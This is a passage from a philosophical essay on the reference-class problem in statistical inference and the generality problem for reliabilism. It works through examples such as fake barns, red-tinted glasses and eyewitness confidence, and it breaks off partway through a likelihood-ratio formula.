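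Pollock's rules for perception alone give her a poor answer. Under PERCEPTUAL-UNRELIABILITY, a lower figure defeats an inference based on a higher one, so the county's 20% would defeat an inference based on the ridge's 90%, and her percept would provide no support. She can avoid this by using the ridge figure in a statistical syllogism, which gives "it is a barn" a strength of 0.8, but she then needs a reason to use that figure instead of the county's.

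The usual reason is a rule that the philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed in 1949. *Computing Reference Classes* (Loui 1986) summarises the rule as saying that we should use the narrowest class that includes the case and has adequate statistics. For the driver, that class is the ridge.

The rule seems obvious, and Thorn, in *On the Preference for More Specific Reference Classes*, remarks that its supporters have put little effort into arguing for it. Thorn defends it on grounds of accuracy. The driver can't tell the ten structures on the ridge apart, so she has to give each the same credence of being a barn. On the squared-error measure from the pilot's case, where lower is better, a credence of 0.2 averages 0.58 over the ten structures, a credence of 0.99 averages 0.098, and a credence of 0.9 averages 0.09, the lowest possible. Thorn proves that the same credence does best on every "proper"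 scoring rule, meaning one on which people expect to do best by reporting the credence they really have.

The argument depends on the choice of scoring rule. If we scored the driver by the plain distance between her credence and the truth, she would do better with a credence of 1 (an average distance of 0.10) than with 0.9 (0.18). But that measure rewards exaggeration, which is a good reason not to use it. A more serious limitation is that the argument works only if she knows the frequency in the narrow class, and often she won't.

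### Narrow classes and poor data

Narrower classes have fewer members, so people usually know less about them. The driver may have an exact figure for the county but only a rough one for the ridge. Henry Kyburg and Choh Man Teng proposed rules for such cases in 2001. Wallmann (2017) describes them in *A Bayesian Solution to the Conflict of Narrowness and Precision in Direct Inference*. Under these rules, each class has a range of possible frequencies, and an exact figure counts as a range with no width.

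- If one range lies inside the other, use the tighter range, even if it belongs to the broader class.
- If neither range lies inside the other, use the range for the narrower class.
- If neither class is narrower than the other, use the range that runs from the lowest figure to the highest.

These rules keep a vague figure for a small class from overriding a good figure for a large one. But Wallmann shows that their results can change abruptly. Suppose the driver knows that 20% of the county's structures are real barns, and that between 20% and 60% of the ridge's are. The county figure lies inside the ridge's range, so her estimate for the ridge is 20%. If one of the county's barns off the ridge then turns out to be fake, the county figure drops to 19%. That is outside the ridge's range, so her estimate becomes "between 20% and 60%". Finding a fake elsewhere in the county has raised her estimate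 for the ridge.

The rules can also leave useful evidence unused. In an example that Thorn adapts from M. Stone, 51% of all the balls in one company's urns are red. One urn holds 100 balls, and we can see that 49 of them are white. Between 0% and 51% of the balls in this urn are therefore red, and the share is 51% only if all the other balls are red. Kyburg and Teng's rules still give a probability of 0.51 that a ball from this urn is red, because 51% is inside that range. This is clearly too high. Pollock's theory of direct inference gives the same answer, because the information about the urn doesn't contradict the figure for the company.

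In *Direct Inference from Imprecise Frequencies*, Thorn concludes that even slight information about a narrower class defeats an inference from the broader one, provided the narrower class isn't artificial. People have slight information about a great many classes, so this rule alone would leave them unable to say much about anything. Thorn therefore also proposes a way to estimate the frequency in the narrower class.

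Suppose an army company has 100 soldiers, 25 of them sergeants or corporals. Its command unit has ten members, and we know that either two or three of these are sergeants or corporals. Thorn considers every possible group of ten soldiers from the company that contains two or three of them. Of these groups, 51.5% contain two and 48.5% contain three. Using these percentages as probabilities, we can estimate the chance that a given member of the command unit is a sergeant or corporal:

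0.515 × 0.2 + 0.485 × 0.3 = 0.2485

Wallmann objects that small changes to the example give odd results. The estimate is about 0.27 if the unit has either two or four sergeants and corporals, but about 0.22 if it has either two or six. Raising one of the possible numbers lowers the estimate because very few groups of ten contain as many as six.

That would be the right answer if someone had picked the command unit by lot, but armies choose who goes into a command unit, and the structures on a ridge aren't a random selection from the county. Suppose the driver knows that either two or nine of the ridge's ten structures are barns. Among all the possible sets of ten structures from the county, those with two barns outnumber those with nine by about 400,000 to one, so on Thorn's method she should be practically certain that the ridge has only two. Yet she can easily imagine why it might have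 nine, for example because the hoaxers couldn't get their lorry up the hill.

Wallmann argues that people pick out classes such as "men of 32" or "structures on this ridge" because they suspect that membership makes a difference, so the classes they reason from aren't arbitrary. In a population of 1,000 where 25% have some property, 95% of all possible groups of 100 have a rate between 17% and 33%. Smoking rates in the United States vary by sex, age, education and poverty far more than this kind of calculation would lead us to expect.

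Wallmann therefore recommends a Bayesian estimate. Its prior, which he calls a natural distribution, describes how much frequencies vary among the classes people actually use. We then update this prior with the data about the narrower class. Suppose we know that 27.3% of Austrian men smoke, but only that the rate among men of Roland's age, 32, is between 20% and 50%. Kyburg and Teng's rules give 27.3% as the probability that Roland smokes, as if we knew nothing about men of his age. Thorn's counting method gives almost the same answer, because nearly all large groups of Austrian men have a smoking rate close to 27.3%.

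The range must have come from somewhere, though. Suppose a survey of 40 men aged 32 found that 14 of them, or 35%, smoked. We can treat the national figure as a prior worth some number of earlier cases, as with the test of the new lamps. It might deserve the weight of only 20 cases if smoking rates vary a lot between age groups, but 200 if they vary little.

| Weight of the national figure | After 14 smokers in 40 | After 140 smokers in 400 |
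|---|---|---|
| 20 earlier cases | 32% | 35% |
| 200 earlier cases | 29% | 32% |

The estimate starts near the national figure and moves towards the figure for Roland's age group as the survey grows. It doesn't jump when a number crosses the edge of a range, and values in the middle of the range count for more than those at its ends.

Wallmann doesn't specify the natural distribution, which is a weakness. He suggests that researchers could collect the inferences people make and record how much the frequencies in their classes vary. That seems feasible for smoking but not for fake barns, where the driver would have to guess how unevenly hoaxers distribute the fakes. It is also somewhat odd for the right prior to depend on which classes people use, since they could change it by adopting less sensible ones. Still, a rough guess about how much ridges differ is better than treating the ridge as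 a random sample of structures.

Thorn has accepted part of the criticism. Suppose that 80% of a class of 10,000 have some property, and a sample shows that the rate in a subclass of 1,000 is between 45% and 55%. The counting method puts the rate at 54.97%, very near the top of the range. Thorn agrees that this takes too little account of the sample, and proposes combining the two kinds of evidence. He still defends the counting method where the range is known rather than estimated from a sample. Wallmann's objection seems to apply there too, because the subclass is no more random in that case.

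### Tinted glasses in red light

The ridge lies inside the county, but many circumstances overlap without one containing the other. Suppose an agent is wearing red-tinted glasses in red light, and a ball looks red to it. The agent knows that the accuracy of such percepts is 0.8 with the glasses, 0.7 in the light and 0.99 normally, but it has no record of their accuracy with the glasses and the light together. Given only the separate figures, the laws of probability allow the combined one to be almost anything from 0 to 1.

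Reichenbach advised drawing no conclusion and collecting more data, but an agent can't always do that. Pollock (2007), in *Probable Probabilities*, points out that 300 simple facts can combine in 2³⁰⁰ ways, or about 10⁹⁰, while estimates of the number of elementary particles in the universe go up to only 10⁸⁵. No agent could store a separate figure for every combination, so it needs some way to estimate the figures it lacks.

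Pollock's rules of 1998 simply use the weaker figure, 0.7. His later formula is very different. Pollock, in *Joint Probabilities*, writes r and s for the two separate figures and a for the figure in the background class, which here consists of everything that looks red to the agent:

combined figure = rs(1 − a) / [a(1 − r − s) + rs]

With 0.8, 0.7 and 0.99, this is 0.0056 / 0.065, or about 0.09. The ball is probably red if the agent considers only the glasses or only the light, but almost certainly not red if it considers both.

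Pollock reaches the formula by a counting argument. He considers all the ways of choosing three subsets of a very large set so that they have the proportions r, s and a. In almost all of them, the combined proportion is very close to the one the formula gives. Pollock insists that this argument does not assume independence. But assuming that the two circumstances are independent gives exactly the same formula, and makes it easier to see when the formula will work.

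1. Express each figure as odds, the chance that the ball is red divided by the chance that it isn't. An accuracy of 0.99 is odds of 99 to 1, 0.8 is 4 to 1, and 0.7 is about 2.33 to 1.
2. Learning about the glasses takes the odds from 99 to 4, which divides them by 24.75. Learning about the light takes them from 99 to 2.33, which divides them by about 42.4.
3. Assume that glasses and red light occur independently of each other among the red-looking things that are red, and also among the red-looking things that aren't. Then news of the light has the same effect on the odds whether or not the agent already knows about the glasses.
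4. Both pieces of news together therefore divide the odds by 24.75 × 42.4, or about 1,050. The new odds are 99 / 1,050, or 0.094 to 1, which is a probability of about 0.09.

The new odds are [r / (1 − r)] × [s / (1 − s)] × [(1 − a) / a], and converting them to a probability gives Pollock's formula.

Two red filters don't meet the assumption in step 3. When a white ball looks red, something has usually made it look red, and either filter may be enough. If the light is red, it can explain the ball's appearance without the glasses. So among things that look red but aren't, finding that the light is red makes it less likely that the agent is also wearing the glasses.

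A simple model shows how far off the formula is. Suppose that half the things the agent looks at are red, that red things always look red, and that mistakes in normal conditions are rare enough to ignore. Through the glasses, 80% of the things that look red are red, so for every 100 red things, 25 others also look red. In the red light the figure is 70%, so about 43 others do. Since half of the things are red, 25 out of every 100 things that aren't red look red through the glasses, and about 43 out of every 100 do in the red light.

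If the glasses and the light affect different things independently, about 57 of every 100 things that aren't red will look red when the agent has both, and accuracy will be 0.64. If everything that looks red through the glasses would also look red in the light, accuracy will be 0.7. Even if everything looked red, accuracy would be 0.5. It can't fall to 0.09, because more than 1,000 of every 100 things that aren't red would have to look red.

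The only evidence about the ball is how it looks, and the glasses and the light both affect how much that evidence is worth. The formula goes wrong because it treats the glasses and the light as two pieces of evidence against the ball's being red. Pollock's own examples are two sensors that both detect a distant event, and a patient called Bernard who tests positive for a rare disease on two unrelated tests. Each test does provide separate evidence about Bernard, so the formula is correct if the tests' errors are independent.

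If 1% of patients have Bernard's disease, and either positive result alone raises the probability to 50%, then two independent positive results should make it very likely that he has it. The formula's combined figure of 0.99 is therefore quite reasonable here, though Thorn, in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*, finds it peculiar that these numbers produce such a high result. Thorn's criticism is stronger when the background class consists of all objects. Hardly any objects are gun owners, but that doesn't help us judge whether a particular man owns a gun. So the formula needs a sensible background class, and choosing one raises the reference-class problem again.

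Thorn's own solution compares pairs of things and doesn't use a background figure. Suppose 80 of 100 red-looking things seen through the glasses are red, and 70 of 100 red-looking things seen in red light are red. There are 10,000 possible pairs with one thing from each group. The solution counts only the pairs whose members match, meaning that both are red or neither is. Both are red in 80 × 70 = 5,600 pairs and neither is in 20 × 30 = 600, so both are red in 5,600 of the 6,200 matching pairs, or about 90%.

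The ball that the agent is looking at belongs to both groups, so we can pair it with itself, and it certainly matches itself. Thorn argues that the class of matching pairs is more specific than either group, so the preference for specific classes allows the agent to conclude that the ball is red with a probability of 0.90. In general:

combined figure = rs / [rs + (1 − r)(1 − s)]

Loui gives the same formula, written differently, and notes that using it is like making a kind of independence assumption. Pollock's formula reduces to it when a is 0.5.

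In Thorn's example, 60% of the people in a building's south-facing flats own cars, and 40% of the people on its third floor do. Robert lives in a south-facing flat on the third floor. The formula gives a probability of 0.5 that he owns a car, which seems fair, since one figure is as far above 0.5 as the other is below it. If both figures are above 0.5, the combined probability is higher than either.

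This is the wrong result for the glasses and the light, because it implies that an agent in red light could raise its accuracy from 0.7 to 0.9 by putting on red-tinted glasses. Thorn can reply that his solution is only for people who know nothing further about the combination. Anyone who understands what red filters do knows that a second one won't correct the first, so the formula doesn't apply. The reply is correct, but it leaves the agent with no accuracy figure for the combination.

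The pairs also raise a technical problem. We could just as well form triples, with one thing seen through the glasses and two seen in the light, and keep those in which all three match. With the figures 0.8 and 0.7, this would give 0.96 instead of 0.90. Thorn answers that a still more specific class, triples whose last two members are the same thing, gives 0.90 again. Someone could then move on to groups of four, and so on without end. To prevent this, Thorn limits the size of the groups, though he admits he knows of no direct and compelling argument for a limit.

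| Method | Accuracy with both glasses and red light |
|---|---|
| Reichenbach's rule | No figure without more data |
| Pollock's rules of 1998 | 0.7 |
| Kyburg and Teng's rules | Between 0.7 and 0.8 |
| Pollock's later formula | 0.09 |
| Thorn's matching pairs | 0.90 |
| The model of two red filters, with half of all things red | Between 0.60 and 0.70 |

The last range reaches its lower end when the glasses and the light never affect the same things. Kyburg and Teng's range overlaps with the last range only at 0.7, so their cautious answer is probably wrong too.

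Pollock's original rules do better in this comparison than his later formula. If neither filter can correct the other, the lower figure is an upper limit on the combined one, and his reliability defeater requires only an upper limit. The rules' only error is to treat this limit as the true figure, which gives the percept a strength of 0.4. If the accuracy is actually 0.64, the strength should be about 0.27. The agent can do this well only because it knows how the filters work.

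### Classes made to order

The classes so far have been fairly natural, but anyone can invent a class that gives whatever figure they like. In Thorn's example, 40% of dogs and 70% of dachshunds live for at least twelve years, and Flint is a dachshund. Under Reichenbach's rule, we use the figure for dachshunds, so Flint has a 70% chance of reaching twelve. But Flint also belongs to the class made up of himself and all the dachshunds that die before they are twelve. If there are 100 dachshunds, this class has 30 or 31 members, and only Flint could reach twelve. Based on this class, his chance would be at most 1 in 31.

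Philosophers call such classes gerrymandered, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to produce a chosen result. Reichenbach's rule favours this one because it is narrower than the class of dachshunds. The driver could construct a similar class on the ridge, made up of the structure in front of her and the ridge's one fake. It is narrower than the class of all structures on the ridge, and at most half of its members are barns.

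Other artificial classes are too broad. Thorn takes an example from Pollock about a sea tortoise called Herman. At least 90% of birds can fly, and there are at least ten times as many birds as sea tortoises, so at least 9 in 11 "birds or sea tortoises" can fly. Herman is in this class, so it seems he can probably fly.

Preferring narrower classes would solve this problem if we had a figure for sea tortoises, since they are a narrower class than "birds or sea tortoises". But if we have no information about whether sea tortoises fly, the only figure available is the one for the artificial class. The same is true of the man born in the first second of the twentieth century, unless somebody has recorded how well people born in that second see colours. So the preference blocks artificial "or" classes only when we have good data about the part that the object belongs to, and we usually won't.

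The conclusion can be artificial, just as the reference class can. In Thorn's example, more than 90% of Mondays are working days, so more than 90% of Mondays are "either working days or Aristotle's birthday". Next Monday is a public holiday, not a working day. If we could still use the second statistic, we could conclude that next Monday is very probably Aristotle's birthday. Pollock's example of the shop on fire uses the same kind of artificial conclusion.

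Kyburg and Pollock excluded these cases by requiring classes to be projectible, but they couldn't define "projectible". Thorn tries to do better by starting from an assumption behind direct inference. When we apply a statistic for a class to an object, we assume that the object is as likely to have the property as a member picked at random. We can't assume this if we know something relevant that sets the object apart from the other members.

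Thorn tests a class by picking out a part of it that contains the object. He then compares what we know about that part and the rest of the class with what we would know if we had separated off an unidentified part of the same size. If we know more, the object is not a typical member as far as we can tell. Flint fails this test. If we remove him from his gerrymandered class, we can be certain that none of the remaining dogs reaches twelve. We couldn't be certain after removing an unidentified member, since Flint might still be among those left. Herman fails too. If we remove the sea tortoises, we know that at least 90% of the remaining creatures can fly, which we couldn't know after removing an unidentified group of the same size.

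Thorn applies the test to the reasoning behind a figure. A figure is relevant if we can justify it without singling out a part of the class that fails the test. We can work out the figure for Flint's class only by treating Flint separately from the other dogs, and the figure for "birds or sea tortoises" only by using what we know about birds.

This seems a clear improvement on OSCAR's test, which rejects every "or" condition. Suppose an agent knows that the light is red or orange but can't tell which, and it has a figure for how accurate its colour vision is in such light. Nothing sets its present situation apart from the others in the class, so on Thorn's test it can use the figure. If it knew that the light was red, and the figure came entirely from tests in orange light, using the figure would repeat the mistake made with Herman. The "or" causes no problem until the agent knows which side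 of it applies. Coining a new word for the class doesn't avoid the problem if the agent still has to split the class up to justify the figure.

Thorn acknowledges that the test is often impractical, because showing that a figure is irrelevant would require considering every possible way of justifying it. He replies that people need to check only the figures they intend to use, and that one acceptable justification is enough. In a later paper he more cautiously describes his criteria as ones he "purports to provide".

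The driver can clearly apply the figure for the ridge to the structure in front of her. The farmer counted nine barns among the ten structures there, and the driver knows nothing that sets this one apart from the rest. If she then noticed that it had no back wall, she could no longer use the figure for it.

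## How narrowly a belief-forming process should be described

The driver on the ridge had several figures for her accuracy and needed to choose one. Process reliabilists face a similar choice about every belief, even when the believer has no figures. To say whether a belief is justified, they have to say which process produced it, and one act of seeing fits many descriptions.

Suppose Smith looks out of her window at dusk, sees a maple 40 metres away and believes that it is a maple. We can describe the process that produced her belief as vision, as vision in dim light, or as vision of a maple at 40 metres in dim light. Vision is usually right, but vision in dim light is right less often. Under the longest description she can't be wrong, because that description includes the fact that the tree is a maple.

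The events in Smith's eyes and brain happened only once, so it makes no sense to ask how often they lead to true beliefs. We can ask that only about a type of process, and the answer depends on which type we choose, a difficulty known as the generality problem.

### What would count as a solution

Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, use an easier case, in which Smith sees a nearby maple clearly through her window on a sunny afternoon. Her belief that it is a maple is plainly justified. Yet because the window is a solid obstruction, her process can also be described as classifying a tree by species from behind a solid obstruction, which people generally do badly. A reliabilist will want to ignore that description, but needs a better reason than that it gives the wrong verdict.

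Conee and Feldman therefore demand a general principle for choosing the type of process. Without one, they think, a reliabilist is like someone who explains every horse race by saying that the winner was "the suitable type" of horse, and decides what was suitable after seeing the result. They also require that each type's reliability plausibly match how well justified beliefs of that type are, and that the principle not rely on another theory of justification. If the only types were "belief based on adequate evidence" and "belief based on inadequate evidence", the theory would be about evidence and reliabilist only in name. They allow the principle to be vague, since "justified" may be vague too.

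Everyday categories don't meet these demands. A quick glance can justify Smith in believing that there is a tree in the garden, but not in believing that it has exactly 4,000 leaves, so "quick glance" is too broad. Scientific categories look more promising, but the same event is an electrochemical process, a perceptual process and a visual process, each a respectable category in some science.

### Dividing a type until nothing more matters

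In 2004 James Beebe proposed a statistical way to find the right type of process. *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?* (Dutant and Olsson 2013) explains and criticises his proposal. Beebe starts with processes that solve the same problem as Smith's, use the same procedure, and occur in minds with the same basic capacities. These conditions still leave too many types, since "identifying a tree in this way on a Wednesday" also meets them.

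Beebe then looks for factors that change the probability that the resulting belief is true. A type is homogeneous if no such factor divides it. The right type for Smith's belief is the broadest homogeneous type it belongs to.

Suppose that Smith has used the same method 200 times to conclude that a tree was a maple, with these results:

| Group of judgements | Number | True | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
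| All | 200 | 156 | 78% |
| Bright light | 100 | 96 | 96% |
| Dim light | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Dim light, Wednesdays | 15 | 9 | 60% |
| Dim light, other days | 85 | 51 | 60% |
| Dim light, true judgements only | 60 | 60 | 100% |
| Dim light, false judgements only | 40 | 0 | 0% |

The light affects her accuracy, but the day of the week doesn't. So if nothing else mattered, the right type for her belief at dusk would be "identifying a tree in dim light", with an accuracy of 60%. This seems sensible, because the type covers many occasions and takes account of the dusk.

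The trouble comes from the last two rows. Whether a judgement is true is itself a factor that changes the probability that it is true. Dutant and Olsson use this to prove that Beebe's method can't work:

1. Suppose the method selects a type T for some true belief. T must then be homogeneous.
2. Take only those members of T that led to true beliefs. They solve the same problem by the same procedure in the same kind of mind, so they also qualify as a type, and its accuracy is 100%.
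3. If the accuracy of T were below 100%, this narrower type would divide it, and T wouldn't be homogeneous. So the accuracy of T is 100%.
4. By the same reasoning, any type that the method selects for a false belief has an accuracy of 0%.

So the method either selects no type or counts every true belief as reliably formed and every false one as unreliably formed. On the second option, Smith's true belief at dusk would be perfectly justified, although she is wrong 40% of the time in such light. Each of her four mistakes in bright light would be completely unjustified, although the process she used is right 96% of the time.

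### Attempts to prevent the collapse

Dutant and Olsson show that ignoring small differences in accuracy doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a factor counts only if it changes accuracy by at least 20 percentage points. Any type that contains both true and false beliefs has an accuracy at least 50 points away from 100% or from 0%, so either its true beliefs or its false ones still form a group that counts. In bright light, for example, the four false beliefs form a group with an accuracy of 0% instead of 96%. Counting only factors that change whether a process is reliable doesn't help either, because a group of only true beliefs is always reliable and a group of only false ones is always unreliable.

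A more promising idea is to exclude any group that we can pick out only by checking whether its beliefs are true. Wesley Salmon included this restriction in the theory of probability that Beebe adapted, but Beebe left it out. Dutant and Olsson reply with a version of Smith who calls any tree with biggish leaves a maple. She is right much more often when there are maples nearby, and we can describe that situation without mentioning whether she is right. So if she is among maples, her careless method may count as reliable.

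They conclude that the approach measures how probable it is that a particular belief is true in its exact circumstances, not how well the person formed it. This is a strong objection to a theory of justification, but it matters less for reliability defeaters, because someone deciding whether to trust this careless Smith would want to know how common maples were nearby. Pollock's predictive accuracy also depends on such facts, as it did on the storeroom's stock of balls.

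Dutant and Olsson also argue that there may be no single broadest type. Suppose Smith is always right when she is close to a tree or the light is bright, and always wrong otherwise. If she is close to a tree in bright light, "close up" and "in bright light" are both homogeneous, and neither includes the other. This kind of tie looks harmless, though, because her belief also belongs to the narrower type "close up in bright light". Since no factor that matters divides either of the broader types, the narrower type must be as accurate as each of them, so her reliability is the same whichever of the two we use.

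In *A New Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem*, Kampa tries to save the approach with a different restriction. A narrower group counts only if its judgements solve a narrower problem, use a narrower procedure or come from a narrower kind of mind. Smith's true and false judgements in dim light don't differ in any of these ways, so they stay in the same group and its accuracy remains 60%.

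However, the light doesn't obviously change her problem, her procedure or her mind either. If it doesn't, the method has to use the 78% figure, which covers all 200 judgements. Kampa answers that inputs partly define a problem, and that good and bad viewing conditions supply different inputs. For example, someone who sees a duck on a sunny day and someone who sees one in fog are solving different problems, even though both conclude that there is a duck in the pond.

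Tolly (2019), in *Rejecting the New Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem*, objects that Kampa's proposal either makes types far too narrow or fails to clarify what reliabilism implies, depending on how we interpret it. If any difference in input is enough, we can group together just those images that lead Smith to true beliefs. The collapse then returns, except where a maple and some other tree produce exactly the same image. If only some differences are enough, we need a rule for how finely to divide the inputs, and that is much the same problem as before. Kampa suggests that inputs need be no finer than the perceiver's concepts, so that someone without the concept of mauve has an input of purple. But then the two people at the pond may both have the input "duck", and the fog would make no difference.

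### Taking the types from psychology

In *Algorithm and Parameters*, Lyons classifies processes using cognitive psychology instead of statistics. An algorithm here is a step-by-step procedure for turning inputs into outputs. People can multiply two numbers by looking up the answer in a table, by repeated addition or by the method they learned at school, and these are different algorithms even when the answers agree. A parameter is a psychological variable, such as attention or the contrast of the image on the retina, whose effect on how an algorithm runs follows some psychological law. Two beliefs come from the same type of process if the same algorithms produced them with the same parameter values.

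The type for Smith's belief would be something like "recognising natural objects by sight, with this much contrast, this size of image and this much attention". Dusk matters because it changes the contrast. The window doesn't matter unless the glass is frosted or stained, and the fact that it is Wednesday doesn't matter because no psychological law refers to days of the week. Truth isn't a parameter either, because whether a belief turns out true has no effect on the processing that led to it. Lyons therefore avoids the collapse without adding a special rule against it.

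Lyons also needs to prevent people from dividing algorithms at will, for instance into one for recognising dogs and another for recognising cats. He treats two abilities as one algorithm unless brain damage could remove one and leave the other. Another worry is that a type might have only one actual member, because its exact parameter values might never recur. Lyons replies that reliability depends on what would happen in other cases as well as what did happen. For example, a coin that is tossed once and then destroyed needn't have been biased, even though all its actual tosses had the same result.

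Suppose someone "multiplies" numbers by adding them. She gets the right answer for 2 × 2, but Lyons's theory implies that she isn't justified in believing it, because the same algorithm nearly always fails. That seems correct. A harder case is a birdwatcher who uses one algorithm for all birds and, without knowing it, is much better at identifying some species than others. Lyons accepts that, at least in some such cases, all her identifications are equally justified. Even if he is right, if someone told her how accurate she is with each species, she would have a reliability defeater for some identifications and not for others. So the process types that suit a theory of justification may be too broad for working out what such evidence defeats.

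Lyons's types also leave out the surroundings. Nothing in the driver's head has to change when she enters the county with the fake barns, so she goes on using the same process. Lyons treats the choice of surroundings for measuring a process's reliability as a separate question, and he doesn't try to answer it. He asks, for instance, whether a process counts as reliable here if it works beside these rocks but not a few feet away.

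Buijsman's (2023) *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?* shows how much can depend on how narrowly the process is described. In one example, a woman believes whatever an image-recognition program reports about pictures she can't see. Such a program might be right about more than 90% of the images its designers kept back for testing. But when researchers tested one in 2019 on vehicles rotated into many positions, it was wrong about 97% of the positions. The woman's own thinking is the same whatever the picture, so Lyons's method puts all her beliefs into one type.

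Buijsman concludes that we should measure a process's reliability only over cases in which the input and the content of the belief are suitably similar to the actual ones. This fits the way people use instruments, but we then have to decide how similar the cases must be. Buijsman accepts that the range of cases needs a minimum size, and that we mustn't choose it because the process does well there. Without these limits, adding would count as a reliable way to multiply 2 by 2, because it gives the right answer in that one case.

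### Whether every theory has the problem

Bishop (2009), in *Why the generality problem is everybody's problem*, argues that the difficulty affects reliabilism's rivals too, because people often justify a belief by citing the track record of the method that led to it. In his example, a doctor has to judge whether a heart attack patient is at high risk of dying from another within 30 days. She follows a short list of questions about blood pressure, age and heart rhythm, which she knows to be more accurate than doctors' own judgements. Her knowledge of the method's record seems to justify her conclusion that the patient is at low risk. But her reasoning also belongs to countless other types, many of them unreliable. Any theory that accepts her justification has to explain why the record of the method she used is the one that counts.

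We can't say that the relevant type is just the one the believer decided to use. Bishop imagines Paula, who does a few thousand sums between noon and 4:55 and then spends five minutes forming absurdly optimistic beliefs about her future. She defends these beliefs by pointing out that nearly all the beliefs she forms between noon and five are true. She chose this type, and it is even more reliable than Sandra's method, but her optimism is still unjustified.

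Conee (2013), in *The specificity of the generality problem*, responds to Bishop's argument. One possible response is that other theories can use Paula's evidence to explain her mistake. She knows that her last few beliefs weren't sums, and only the sums give her a reason to expect high accuracy, so her class fails Thorn's test in the same way as "birds or sea tortoises" did. A reliabilist can't explain the mistake this way as easily, because a reliabilist theory is supposed to define justification without the idea of a reason.

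Pollock's account has a similar advantage, because it uses only the figures the agent has and the circumstances the agent has reason to think it is in. The collapse proof doesn't apply to such an account. Smith could use the figure of 100% for true judgements in dim light only if she had a reason to think her present judgement was one of the true ones, and then she wouldn't need the figure. Beebe's types, by contrast, had to be homogeneous whether or not anyone knew what divided them.

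But Smith may still have to choose among the figures she has. Suppose she knows she is right about 60% of trees at dusk and 85% of trees in her own garden. If she is looking at a tree in her garden at dusk, she faces the same difficulty as the agent wearing tinted glasses in red light.

Pollock also has to choose how broadly to group percepts when an agent has no figures for their reliability. OSCAR's rule PERCEPTION gives every percept a strength of 0.98, whether it is of a ball at arm's length or a distant shape at dusk. A designer who wanted to vary the strength would have to decide how finely to divide percepts.

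Bishop is therefore right that other theories face some version of the problem. He is less convincing when he says he sees no reason to think their version is any easier. Choosing among a few known figures, using everything else one knows, is a smaller task than finding the one correct type for every belief anybody has.

### Whether there is a correct class to find

Hájek points out that "Which class is the right one?" can mean either "Is some class objectively correct, so that the frequency in it is *the* probability that Smith's belief is true?" or "Which class should Smith rely on?"

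Hájek thinks that no class needs to be objectively correct, because every probability is relative to some condition. Textbooks usually begin with unconditional probabilities and define the probability of A given B as

P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

Hájek reverses this order and treats conditional probabilities as basic. On this view, Smith's belief has a probability of being true given that she looked at dusk, a probability given that she looked at a tree in her garden, and so on, and it is a mistake to look for a single one. These probabilities can differ without contradicting one another, just as a town can be north of one city and south of another.

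If reliability is always relative to a description, reliabilists must either accept that justification is relative too or explain why one description should count over the others. Mark Heller argued in 1995 that context determines which description counts, but Dutant and Olsson report that Goldman, Conee and Feldman all doubt that a context will always single out just one.

Hájek concedes that his view doesn't settle which probability a person should rely on. Smith still has to decide whether to tell her neighbour that the tree is a maple. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can efficiently reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but can't solve it for a single individual.

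### "My vision is unreliable here"

If Hájek is right, this sentence is incomplete until the speaker makes clear what she means by "my vision" and "here". The visitor's figure of 20% under the red lamps applies only to colours, so it gives her no reason to distrust her judgements of shape or her reading of the light meter.

"Here" could mean "under these lamps" or "in this storeroom", but neither alone determines the 20% figure, which depends on both the lamps and the stock of balls. Her complete claim would be "when a ball from this stock looks red to me under these lamps, it is red 20% of the time". If she takes one of the lamps to another room, she should expect white things to look red under it too, but she shouldn't expect the same 20%.

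She doesn't always need to be so exact. Suppose she has one figure of 20% for this storeroom and another of 35% for red-lit rooms in general. By Pollock's rules, either figure means that her percept gives her no reason to believe the ball is red, so she can stop relying on it without deciding which figure is better. If one of the figures were 90%, she would have to choose between them.

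## What measured accuracy in a group says about one judgement

Suppose researchers collect 100 identifications by witnesses who saw a stranger in poor light, and 60 are right. A juror who knows only this should be 60% confident in each identification. But suppose 20 of the witnesses said they were sure, and 18 of them were right, while only 42 of the 80 who hesitated were right.

The poor light is a reliability defeater for all 100 witnesses, but it weakens the hesitant witnesses' identifications far more. On Pollock's scale, the sure witnesses' accuracy of 90% gives an identification a strength of 0.8, while the hesitant witnesses' 52.5% gives it a strength of 0.05. By the usual preference for narrower classes, the juror should use the figure for her witness's group.

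These counts are invented, but psychologists have argued for about a decade over whether real witnesses are like this. Witnesses rely on memory as well as sight, so the results apply to percepts only with some care.

### Sure witnesses who saw badly

In a photo lineup, the police show a witness a photo of the suspect among photos of five or more "fillers", people who resemble the suspect but whom the police know to be innocent. Psychologists simulate this by staging a crime and showing witnesses lineups, about half of them without the culprit. They usually report a predictive accuracy, namely the share of picked suspects who are guilty.

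Wixted and Wells (2017), in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, argued that juries should take a witness's confidence seriously when the police have tested her properly, although American courts have increasingly told them to put little faith in it. The lineup must be fair, it must be the first test of the witness's memory, the officer must not influence the choice, and the witness must say at once how sure she is. Under those conditions, they found that sure witnesses were "remarkably accurate", often 95% or more. They expected this to hold even for witnesses who had not seen the culprit well.

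Semmler, Dunn and colleagues (2018), in *The role of estimator variables in eyewitness identification*, looked for an effect of distance in data from a 2008 experiment. Researchers had approached about 1,300 people going about their day and asked them to look at a stranger for about ten seconds, from 4–15 or 20–50 metres away. Some participants then tried to pick the stranger from six photos immediately, and others tried a day later.

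Among people who were tested a day later and were sure of their choice, distance made almost no difference to accuracy, which works out from the counts at about 97% for the short distance and 95% for the long one. But only five people in the long-distance group were sure and picked the stranger, and only two were sure and picked someone from a lineup without the stranger. Six more mistakes of that kind would have lowered the 95% to 83%. Among people who were tested immediately and were sure, accuracy fell from 98% at the short distance to 90% at the long one. Semmler and colleagues concentrate on the delayed test because real witnesses usually see a lineup later. For a question about percepts, the immediate tests seem more relevant, since memory has had less time to add errors.

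They explain the delayed result by supposing that people who saw badly know it, and demand a closer match before they call themselves sure. Let x be how well a face matches the witness's memory, in standard deviations above the average for an innocent face. Let d′ be how much better, on average, the culprit's face matches. If the matches follow bell curves of equal width, then

likelihood ratio = exp(d′x − d′²/2)

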